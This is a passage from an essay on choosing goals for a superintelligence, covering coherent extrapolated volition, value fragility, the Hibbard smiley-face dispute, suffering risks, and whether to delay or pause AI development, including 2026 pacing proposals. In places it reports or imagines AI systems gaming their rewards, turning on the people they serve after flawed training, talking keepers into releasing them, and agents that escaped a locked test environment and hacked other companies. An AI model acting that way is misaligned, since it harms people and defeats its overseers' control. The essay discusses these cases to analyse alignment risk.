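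The rest of the definition limits when the machine may act. If people's future views depend on decisions they have not made yet, it should leave their options open. If their wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and settled those wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a firm wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled wish held by 60 per cent. It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined that people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thought this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now.

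CEV also takes into account people's wishes about how it should work. For example, an alcoholic who wishes he didn't crave drink may not want the machine to give that craving any weight. Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point, which would run and then replace itself with whatever people turned out to want. That might be a world government, a few new laws of nature, or nothing, in which case the machine would shut down. Two days after writing the paper, he was revising it because he thought the rules about agreement might belong to a later stage, since they could make the programmers' first mistakes too hard to undo.

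### Why human wishes might lead to the greater good

Everyone who has argued for the greater good has been human, and arguments can change what humans want. Yudkowsky gave a similar reply to people who thought some particular morality should take precedence. If a chain of moral reasoning is so clear that anyone with an open mind must accept it, then the people in the machine's predictions will accept it, and the machine will act on it. He did not expect anyone to find such reasoning, but said he had allowed for it. So if humanity would put the greater good above itself after thinking long and well, a machine following CEV would do the same, even if that harmed humanity.

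This is a good reply to Sebastian Hagen, who wanted more intelligence to work on the question of what matters. A critic would then have to claim that people would not choose the greater good even if they knew more and thought better. That could be true. CEV extrapolates wishes as well as beliefs, so people might see what is right and still not want it. Or human minds might be unable to grasp some moral truths, however much help they get.

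In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a further reason for leaving the details to the machine. Programmers who wrote their own moral views into a superintelligence could make their errors permanent. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Sixteenth-century Parisians burned cats for entertainment, and people who now find that horrifying probably make moral mistakes too. Even the simple theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad leaves open whether two identical happy brains count for twice as much as one.

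Yudkowsky tested his proposal, CEV, by imagining al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes. He would advise them to extrapolate what everyone would want if they knew more, instead of writing in their own present values, and he thought he should take the same advice. Bostrom added that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept CEV, because each expects better-informed people to agree with them. They can't both be right, but until the machine produces an answer, they have less reason to fight over who builds it.

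### Telling the machine to do what is right

Someone who cares only about the greater good might prefer to aim at it directly. Bostrom considered giving a superintelligence the goal of doing what is morally right and letting it work out what that is. Its designers would then not have to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough. The machine would also do the right thing if humanity's wishes turned out to be vicious even after long reflection.

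Bostrom named several risks of building a machine to do what is morally right. Philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means, and a machine that began with a mistaken account of it might do something terrible. Bostrom did not think this counted heavily in favour of CEV, because phrases used to describe CEV, such as "more the people we wished we were", are nearly as hard to define. If there are no moral truths, the machine would have no moral standard to follow. And if it did succeed in doing what is morally right, the result could be very bad for human beings.

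If the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine would probably replace everyone with what Bostrom calls "hedonium", material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) adds a grimmer case, in which the machine discovers that every conscious life contains more suffering than pleasure, and that people wrongly believe they are happy because of how they evolved. The best possible world, on the same moral theory, would be one with no conscious beings.

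Bostrom also proposed letting the machine follow CEV as long as it did nothing morally impermissible, and having it shut down if permissibility made no sense. How well this protects people depends on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few prohibitions, the machine could still do much of what people want. But if the only permissible action is the best one, it would have to make hedonium regardless of what they want.

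Bostrom said he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and use the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure. He thought this was consistent with giving morality great weight. Häggström disagreed, because the choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. He argued that if the galaxy could hold 10⁴⁵ very happy beings, and Bostrom kept it for 10²⁴ slightly less happy ones, Bostrom would be doing more wrong than everyone on Earth has ever done. A murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admitted that he still shared Bostrom's preference.

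In *Superintelligence 24*, Katja Grace (2015) put these questions to an online reading group. One member was shocked by Häggström's objection and thought it inhuman to deny people one galaxy after they had filled more than 99.9 per cent of the universe with good. Another pointed out that dividing the universe won't satisfy every moral view, since someone who only wants to prevent suffering will object to any suffering in the Milky Way.

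Häggström is right about anyone who is certain that only total pleasure matters. Bostrom's compromise makes more sense for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. It achieves nearly all the value possible under the pleasure theory, and most of the value possible under a theory on which existing people have special claims. Bostrom also noted that a demanding goal may have no chance of adoption, in which case even a strict moralist might do more good by supporting a milder one.

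### Comparing the two goals

The following table uses invented figures to compare "do what is right" with CEV. "Reflection" here means the improved human thinking that CEV predicts.

| | Moral truths exist and reflection finds them | Moral truths exist and reflection misses them | There are no moral truths | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Do what is right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
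| CEV | 100 | 40 | 100 | 88 |

The two goals do equally well if reflection finds the moral truths. If reflection misses them, CEV still scores 40, because what people want overlaps with what is right. If there are no moral truths, CEV gives people what they want and the other goal achieves nothing. "Do what is right" scores 60 more than CEV in the second case and 100 less in the third, so it has the higher expected score only if the second case is more than 5/3 as likely as the third. If the chance that there are no moral truths is 0.4, the second case would need a probability of more than 0.67, but only 0.6 remains.

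The result depends heavily on the third column, where the 100 for CEV measures success by human preference. The young Yudkowsky thought that if there were no moral truths, every outcome was worth zero, so he would have put zeros in both rows. "Do what is right" would then win by 60 to 48, and it would still win however small the chance of the second case. But most people who became convinced that there were no moral truths would still care very much whether their children lived, and they might not feel that they needed a moral fact to support the 100.

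Bostrom suggested that a machine told to do what is right could switch to CEV if it found that there were no moral truths. If this always worked, the first goal would score 100 in every column and beat CEV. If it worked with probability f, the goal's expected value would be 60 + 40f, which exceeds 88 when f is above 0.7. But the machine would have to determine correctly whether moral truths exist, which philosophers have argued about for centuries. If it wrongly concluded that they do, it might sacrifice everybody to a moral truth that did not exist.

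The first two columns measure success by morality alone, so an outcome in which every human dies could still score 100. People who want to survive even when it is morally wrong should give "do what is right" less than 100 there.

On one theory of ethics, the second column is almost empty. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains it as the view that a person who asks what is right is asking what people would conclude if they knew more and thought better. If that is what "right" means, no moral truth is beyond the reach of ideal reflection. One person's reflection could still reach different conclusions from humanity's, so even on this view CEV might not do what a particular critic would call right.

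### How a nearly right goal can go wrong

All of this assumes that the machine gets the goal its designers intended. In the 2009 post *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single part of human values could make the future worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery but didn't care whether it discovered anything would spend its existence enjoying an illusion. A mind with every human value except caring about conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

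The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts and each scores 1. If the total is their sum, losing one part removes a tenth of the value, but if the total is their product, losing one part reduces it to zero. Yudkowsky thought that some, but not all, parts of human value combine like a product.

He was also answering people who would rather let the future go its own way than tie it to human prejudices. He said he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not imagine, but he thought this was how the future would look if things went right. In his post *In Praise of Boredom*, he picked out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would matter most. He thought people might even want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these three. He therefore wanted to protect something less narrowly human than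 his critics supposed.

Boredom may be less of an accident than Yudkowsky thought, because new information helps a machine pursue almost any goal. He answered that most machines would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. A more serious objection to his argument is that small differences in values do so much harm only when somebody pursues one set of values to the extreme. Neighbours who disagree about how to live can both do well, because neither controls everything. A goal is also much less fragile if it includes some concern for what others want.

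Fragility is also a problem for CEV, because people's values differ from one another's. If every small difference were disastrous, the future that humanity as a whole would choose might look worthless to many people. A defender of CEV has to hope that people's values would converge on reflection, or that human differences are of a less dangerous kind.

### The dispute over smiling faces

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a nearly right goal was Hibbard's plan for an AI that recognises happiness from people's faces and voices. In the 2001 version, simple machines would learn to do this first, and engineers would then build what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky wrote that such a machine would end up covering the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions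 better than people do and would not be fooled by such pictures.

Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. Any computer can tell a photo of a woman smiling from a picture of a molecular smiley face, because the files contain different 1s and 0s. But suppose people train a machine on three photos of smiles, marked "yes", and several of frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked "no". The categories "smiling human being" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit every label, and nothing in the photos favours one over the other.

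More photos help less than one might expect. A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images. The number of ways to divide them into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to the power of that number. However many images people label, a vast number of divisions will still fit the labels, and which one the machine learns depends on its learning method.

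Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story whose source he had never managed to trace. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed a test on photos it had not seen. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. All the photos with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test could not reveal the mistake because its photos came from the same batch.

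In an email argument about this in June 2006, Hibbard asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. Hibbard thought the tank network was simply stupid. Yudkowsky replied that he meant a failure of friendliness, and that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake from the same examples. By then Hibbard had given up on fixing the machine's concept of happiness in advance and wanted it to keep learning from people. In his 2004 version, people's agreement would show the machine whether it had understood happiness correctly. Yudkowsky thought such a machine would fill space with tiny objects that said "yes".

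Hibbard suggested further safeguards. The machine could give unhappiness more weight than happiness, average the result across people so that it gained nothing from changing their number, and count the dead as maximally unhappy so that it had no motive to kill anyone who was miserable. Each safeguard closes a real loophole, but only one that Hibbard had thought of, and a superintelligence might find others.

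Hibbard was right that machines would get much better at recognising what people mean, as language models have done. But that understanding doesn't help if developers reward a machine for smiles and it learns to pursue whatever earns the reward. Even a machine with a flawless concept of a human smile could, if it were powerful enough, wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) also turned the argument against CEV, observing that Yudkowsky expected his own machine to notice when people screamed but denied that other people's machines could recognise a smile. The complaint is fair, because a machine that predicts what people would want if they were wiser has to sort thoughts into wiser and less wise, which is harder than sorting photographs. Yudkowsky's partial answer was that his machine would stop or call a programmer when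 its predictions became too uncertain, but this would work only if the machine could detect the uncertainty.

### When a near miss is worse than indifference

Some LessWrong readers who discussed Karnofsky's objections feared an AI with a reversed sign in its goals more than an indifferent one. Writers concerned mainly with suffering share this worry about goals that are almost right. Brian Tomasik's essay on near misses, on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines an AI that has a perfect description of human values, apart from the sign, and fills the galaxies with whatever people most dread. He compares this to a typing error in the 2016 US presidential campaign. When Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman received a fraudulent email, an aide meant to call it "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate". Hackers got into the account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

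Tomasik thinks that a reversed sign is unlikely, and that sanity checks and independent teams could catch it. In his other example, an AI asked to fill space with happy creatures makes a small mistake about what a happy mind is, and might create vast numbers of minds with depression or schizophrenia. This would produce less suffering than a reversed sign, because the AI would not be trying to cause any, but there could still be far more than the Earth has ever contained. The experiment in which training on insecure code led GPT-4o to suggest a hired killer is some evidence that a small fault in training can make a model act against the people it is supposed to help.

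Trying to make an AI care about suffering could be harmful. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cared about suffering might prevent all of it, but one whose goal was reversed would produce the maximum. On these figures, the attempt would be expected to do more harm than good if the chance of a reversal were above about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and he doesn't conclude from it that people should stop caring about suffering.

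He suggests that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more work on an AI's goals. With no work, the goals would be too far from human values to count as a near miss, and with perfect work they would match. Nobody knows whether more work now would raise the risk or lower it.

For example, let a good future be worth 1, an indifferent AI 0, and a near miss −k, where k depends on how bad the suffering is and how much weight one gives it. If work on Friendliness leads to a good future with probability 50 per cent and to a near miss with probability 5 per cent, its expected value is 0.5 − 0.05k, which is positive when k is below 10. Cutting the chance of a near miss to 1 per cent would make it positive for any k below 50. Someone who worries about near misses may therefore achieve more by making them rarer than by speeding up or slowing down the whole field. Tomasik recommends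 research into designs that stay well away from the worst outcomes, so that a small error can't lead to them.

He is unsure that an AI with nearly human values would be worse overall than one with unrelated goals. A paperclip maximizer might simulate minds in agony because the results were useful to it, and nothing in its goals would count against it. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst tortures.

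Others argue more broadly that success by ordinary standards could also go badly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that humanity could survive and spread through space without creating anything like a utopia. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that people with very different values have a common interest in preventing them. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns, among other dangers, of an AI that faithfully follows people's present values, which give too little priority to preventing suffering, and makes those values permanent. This is close to the original objection that human values are too narrow. CEV was meant to avoid that problem by looking beyond present values, but this works only if reflection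 would make people care more about suffering.

### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

Hibbard doubted that CEV would produce any answer. The machine would have to predict a range of possible futures, and he saw no reason why one set of wishes should hold across all of them, especially since physicists have not settled the laws of nature. Yudkowsky expected more agreement, partly because some disputes rest on factual mistakes and would disappear if people knew more. He also thought opposing hatreds tend to cancel out, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. But Yudkowsky didn't want to force agreement. If people turned out to want nothing in common, he thought the machine should fail visibly and do no harm.

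Bostrom pointed out that the machine doesn't need to blend every way of life into one. People with different favourite dishes can agree that food should not be poisonous, and the machine could prevent poisoning while letting them cook as they like. But Hibbard had a good practical objection to a project that fails safely. After the project shuts down, nothing stops someone else from building a superintelligence with worse goals.

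People could also agree on something cruel. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 per cent of people would care about fairness after reflection. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters. He admitted this was "a real possibility" under CEV. He would not let programmers write in a list of rights to prevent it, because he thought this would amount to taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He did allow them to refuse to go ahead. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off.

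People today might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky noted that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between black and white people. People today can be trusted to reject a universe full of torture, but they are less reliable judges of a future that is merely shocking.

CEV is most likely to fall short of the greater good when those affected have no vote, like the victims in the case of the 80 per cent. Bostrom asked whether the machine should extrapolate the wishes of foetuses, the dead, people not yet born, animals, digital minds and beings from other planets. One option is to start with all living adults and use their extrapolated wishes to determine whether to include anyone else. Yudkowsky took the same approach to chimpanzees. Animals' interests could still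 count if they were left out at the start, because many people care about animals and more might after reflection. But Bostrom warned that if the machine acts only on broad agreement, an ungenerous minority could block protection for animals or digital minds, and the outcome might be "morally rotten".

Giving animals a vote has its own problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating from the baby's mind alone could lead to something very strange. A cow that knew more and thought faster would be stranger still, and its wishes might be a poor guide to what is good for cows. It would be simpler to have the machine protect the welfare of every being that can suffer, whether or not people would vote for that. This means building in a moral rule, which Yudkowsky refused to do. But as Bostrom told him in 1998, people already know that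 it is wrong to torture the innocent for fun. A rule against creating minds in order to torture them would do very little harm if it turned out to be slightly wrong, and leaving it out could allow more suffering than there has been in all of history.

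## Whether waiting for safety costs more than it saves

It takes time to choose a goal for a superintelligence, make sure the machine has it, and guard against the worst failures. If developers do this work first, the machine arrives later, and some people who are ill today will die before it can help them. So someone can agree that good goals won't appear by themselves and still think that waiting for them does more harm than good.

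### The case for speed

When the young Yudkowsky asked for the Singularity "as fast as possible", he pointed to 150,000 deaths a day. The working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the number at 170,000, most of them from old age or disease. If a superintelligence could cure ageing, each year of delay would mean about 62 million deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder.

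People who want to slow AI development also recognize the harm that delay can do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He also mentions in the essay that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later.

Waiting is also dangerous, because every year brings some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Dangers like these were the young Yudkowsky's main reason for hurrying. Bostrom now adds that AI just short of superintelligence may make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people design bioweapons. If so, a long wait at that point could be worse than an earlier one.

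A third argument is that delay wastes fuel that stars are burning now and that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. He used estimates that machinery around a single star could carry out 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain carries out at most 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ simulated people, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ lives.

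Even if no person could exist on a computer, and we count only ordinary human beings at ten billion people per star, each second of delay in settling space loses more than ten trillion lives. On these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity has ever done.

### Why the stars can wait

Bostrom calculated the cost of delay to argue that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. If the future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout, starting it a year late loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance that it happens at all by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, as much as ten million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom concluded that a one-point cut in existential risk was worth a delay of more than ten million years. Delays that people can cause last years or decades,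 so for a utilitarian almost any effect on the risk matters more than the effect on the date.

People who aren't utilitarians can accept this argument too. They only need to think that the value of good lives adds up, regardless of who lives them or when, even if they think friendship or noble character makes a life good rather than pleasure. The argument still holds if the future is discounted somewhat. But it fails for anyone who thinks that nobody loses anything when a possible person never comes into existence.

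The result is awkward for people who put speed before Friendly AI in the name of the greater good. From an impartial standpoint, the loss of the whole future looks far larger than even the enormous waste of unused stars.

Bostrom used the ten million years to show how much delay a reduction in risk could be worth, not to advise anybody to wait that long. A delay helps only if it lowers the total risk, including the risk of some other disaster during the delay. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and that a year's work would reduce this to 19 per cent. The chance of surviving the launch would rise from 80 to 81 per cent. But if the chance of extinction from another cause during that year is more than about 1.2 per cent, waiting makes survival less likely overall.

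Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the two dangers in this way and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, if the risk from AI has already fallen to 3 per cent, and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, another year lowers it by only 0.3 percentage points, and the background danger may well be as large. Binder also worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept bigger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always help. Presumably a technique that makes a reckless launch somewhat safer could lead someone to launch sooner.

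### Counting only the people alive now

The case for speed is much stronger if the people who matter are those who already exist. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7 per cent. On the simplest model, a superintelligence either saves everyone alive when it arrives or kills them all. A year's delay then loses 0.7 per cent of the people it might have saved, so the delay pays only if it cuts the risk of everyone's death by about 0.7 percentage points. (If the risk is already 50 per cent, a cut of about 0.4 points is enough, because half of those who die during the wait would, on average, have died in the launch anyway.)

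On this count, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about 16 months, while on the other it is worth ten million years. But the two sides disagree much less in practice, because both should want to avoid a disaster during the wait. The table below assumes that launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of a fatal disaster, and that each year of waiting carries a 0.2 per cent risk of a different one. Launching now scores 0.800 on either count, so waiting is better whenever it scores higher than that.

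| Risk from AI after a year's wait | Counting everyone who could ever live | Counting only people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 0.799 | 0.794 |
| 19.5% | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| 19% | 0.808 | 0.802 |

The two sides disagree about waiting only when a year's work lowers the risk by between about 0.16 and 0.75 percentage points. Below that range neither should wait, and above it both should. Most of their argument is then about how useful the extra time would be, a question about engineering and institutions. Without the other disasters, they would disagree over any gain below about 0.6 points.

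In 2003 Bostrom considered people who care only about those who already exist. If nobody then alive could live to enjoy the settlement of space, extinction would mean that each of the six billion people then living lost about 40 years of life. He called that a disaster of roughly the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone with this view could not easily decide which to prioritise. But he thought it rash to put the chance below 1 per cent that breakthroughs would let some of those people live long enough to enjoy space settlement, perhaps for billions of years. With that much to gain, someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of them dying in a catastrophe.

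### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper weighs the harms and benefits of waiting in detail. Bostrom thinks building a superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, which some writers have compared it to. A patient with bad arteries may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and has to decide whether to have it now or wait for a better surgeon.

His first calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If a successful superintelligence let everyone stay as healthy as a 20-year-old, with the same small yearly chance of dying, the average would be about 1,400 years. With a risk x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer life if

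(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If the machine added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

Since the real choice is usually about when to launch, he then let the risk fall over time. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful one. The risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research proceeds. The delay that gives people the longest expected life is

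t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if this comes out negative. With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, some of his results are:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
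| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly reduction in risk is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10 per cent reduction takes a risk of 20 per cent down to 18. Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting gains little.

Bostrom tried several changes to these assumptions. Someone who cares less about distant years has less reason to hurry towards a very long life, so the best delay grows. At a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. But if life after the launch would also be much better than life now, caring less about distant years can shorten the best delay. He also allowed for caution, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their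 remaining years and dying immediately. This lengthened most of the delays, but not by much.

He assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but only 0.7 per cent of people actually die each year, because most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. With 0.7 per cent in the formula, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year rises from eight months to nearly 12 years. The death rate among people alive now will rise as they get older, so the best delay may be closer to ten years. This doesn't affect the 97 per cent figure, but it weakens the claim that only short delays are worthwhile.

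A longer version of the model separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. At first, researchers can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects much faster progress on safety once they have a superintelligence, because they can probe it and get its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best pause is about 16 months. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build superintelligence quickly and then pause before using it widely.

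This advice depends on being able to study a dangerous machine safely, and the argument about first attempts is that we can't. If a superintelligence can talk its keepers into letting it out, the most productive months of research are also the most dangerous. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. Those agents were much less capable than a superintelligence would be.

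The tests in Bostrom's model are also weak, as he admits. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody passes each one nine times out of ten. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, he found that launching after good results and waiting after bad ones does better than any date fixed in advance.

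### Whose operation it is

The eight billion people whom Bostrom compares to a single patient have different interests. An 85-year-old may have little chance of surviving a ten-year delay, while a healthy child would lose very little from it. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, and that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

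He considers the reply that a person who has reached 70 has had a full life and loses little by dying. If that were so, the interests of the young, who would rather wait, would count most. He thinks the idea comes from confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often go with it. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

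Averaging over everyone can justify killing most people to give the rest very long lives. Bostrom says in a footnote that his figure for the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies in the launch. By that calculation, launching a machine would be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97 out of every 100 people, provided the other three lived 1,400 years each. They would live 4,200 years in total, compared with 4,000 if there were no launch and all 100 lived another 40 years. Hardly anyone would accept that. One might answer that a shared gamble is fairer than a massacre because everyone has the same chance of a long life, but then something other than expected years of life matters, and it might count against the gamble as well.

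In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) was dismayed to see such a paper from Bostrom, who had done so much to make people take existential risk seriously. He objected that it leaves out future generations and considers people's well-being rather than what they want. He thinks the average person would accept nowhere near a 95 per cent risk of death in 2030, or even a 1 per cent risk, for a good chance of living to 1,000. He also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

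The point about consent is strong, especially against a comparison with surgery, since surgeons need their patients' permission. It doesn't settle how long to wait, because dying people haven't agreed to a delay either. But most people think exposing someone to a new danger without asking needs more justification than failing to rescue them.

Readers made related complaints in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One said that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality, since they too were all going to die, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good test of whether concern for the living can be the whole of morality.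 Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend it as the whole, but thought it might be one part of a more complicated view and that it was worth finding out what each part implies.

A third reader defended Bostrom, noting that people are having fewer children, that they argue about politics almost entirely in terms of those now living, and that most people in a survey did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. If people mostly care about those who already exist, Bostrom's calculation is closer to their concerns than one that counts everyone who might someday live across the galaxies. But this is evidence about what people care about, and someone who asks what is best impartially may think their concern is too narrow.

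Bostrom left the impartial calculation for later work, which he said he might never do, and denied that his results supported any particular policy. So he didn't take back his 2003 conclusion in the 2026 paper.

### From acceleration to a halt

Yudkowsky's practical advice changed much more than his argument. In 2001 he opposed regulation and wanted people to speed up work on Friendly AI, but by 2025 he and Soares wanted governments to stop everyone from developing advanced AI. As Bostrom describes their proposal, a worldwide treaty would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, but they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely.

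His original premises can support either policy, depending on how long the work would take, and his estimate of that changed. Suppose a careless project is ten years from a superintelligence. If making it Friendly adds a tenth to the work, a careful project of the same size would need 11 years, and with slightly more money or talent it would finish first. It then makes sense to help the careful project. If learning to make one Friendly takes 50 years, no amount of support is likely to close the gap, and the careless project would have to stop for about 40 years for the careful one to catch up.

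Yudkowsky now supports a long halt because he thinks going ahead would almost certainly kill everyone. In 1998 he thought delay made things worse, but he was already willing to accept one that improved the odds, so his position has changed less than it seems.

Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well. This is true of the people alive now but not of humanity, because children replace their parents.

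His more practical worry is that a halt could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to stop again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. Less scrupulous countries might continue in secret. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, AI could advance suddenly once it ended, and people would have had no practice with the intermediate systems. A temporary halt might also become permanent, or need a worldwide enforcement system that a future tyrant could take over.

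These are good reasons to design a halt carefully, though several of them concern a badly run halt. Bostrom prefers that a developer with a lead over its rivals use some of that lead to take extra precautions. This approach needs no new authority and ends by itself when the rivals catch up, but that also means it can't last longer than the lead.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have now signed. They wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for the slowdown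 to start immediately.

Each company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but whatever the others do, each does best for itself by not slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why the employees of competing firms would ask a government to make slowing down possible.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants to slow development during what he regards as the most dangerous period. One proposal would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help create the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

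Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for moving the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection against theft of the model. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is close to the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, since a leading company is giving up part of its lead.

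Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how fast AI will advance, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The forecasters expected the waiting periods to have a larger effect. If developers observed the 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later.

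Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results for superintelligence itself. A 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

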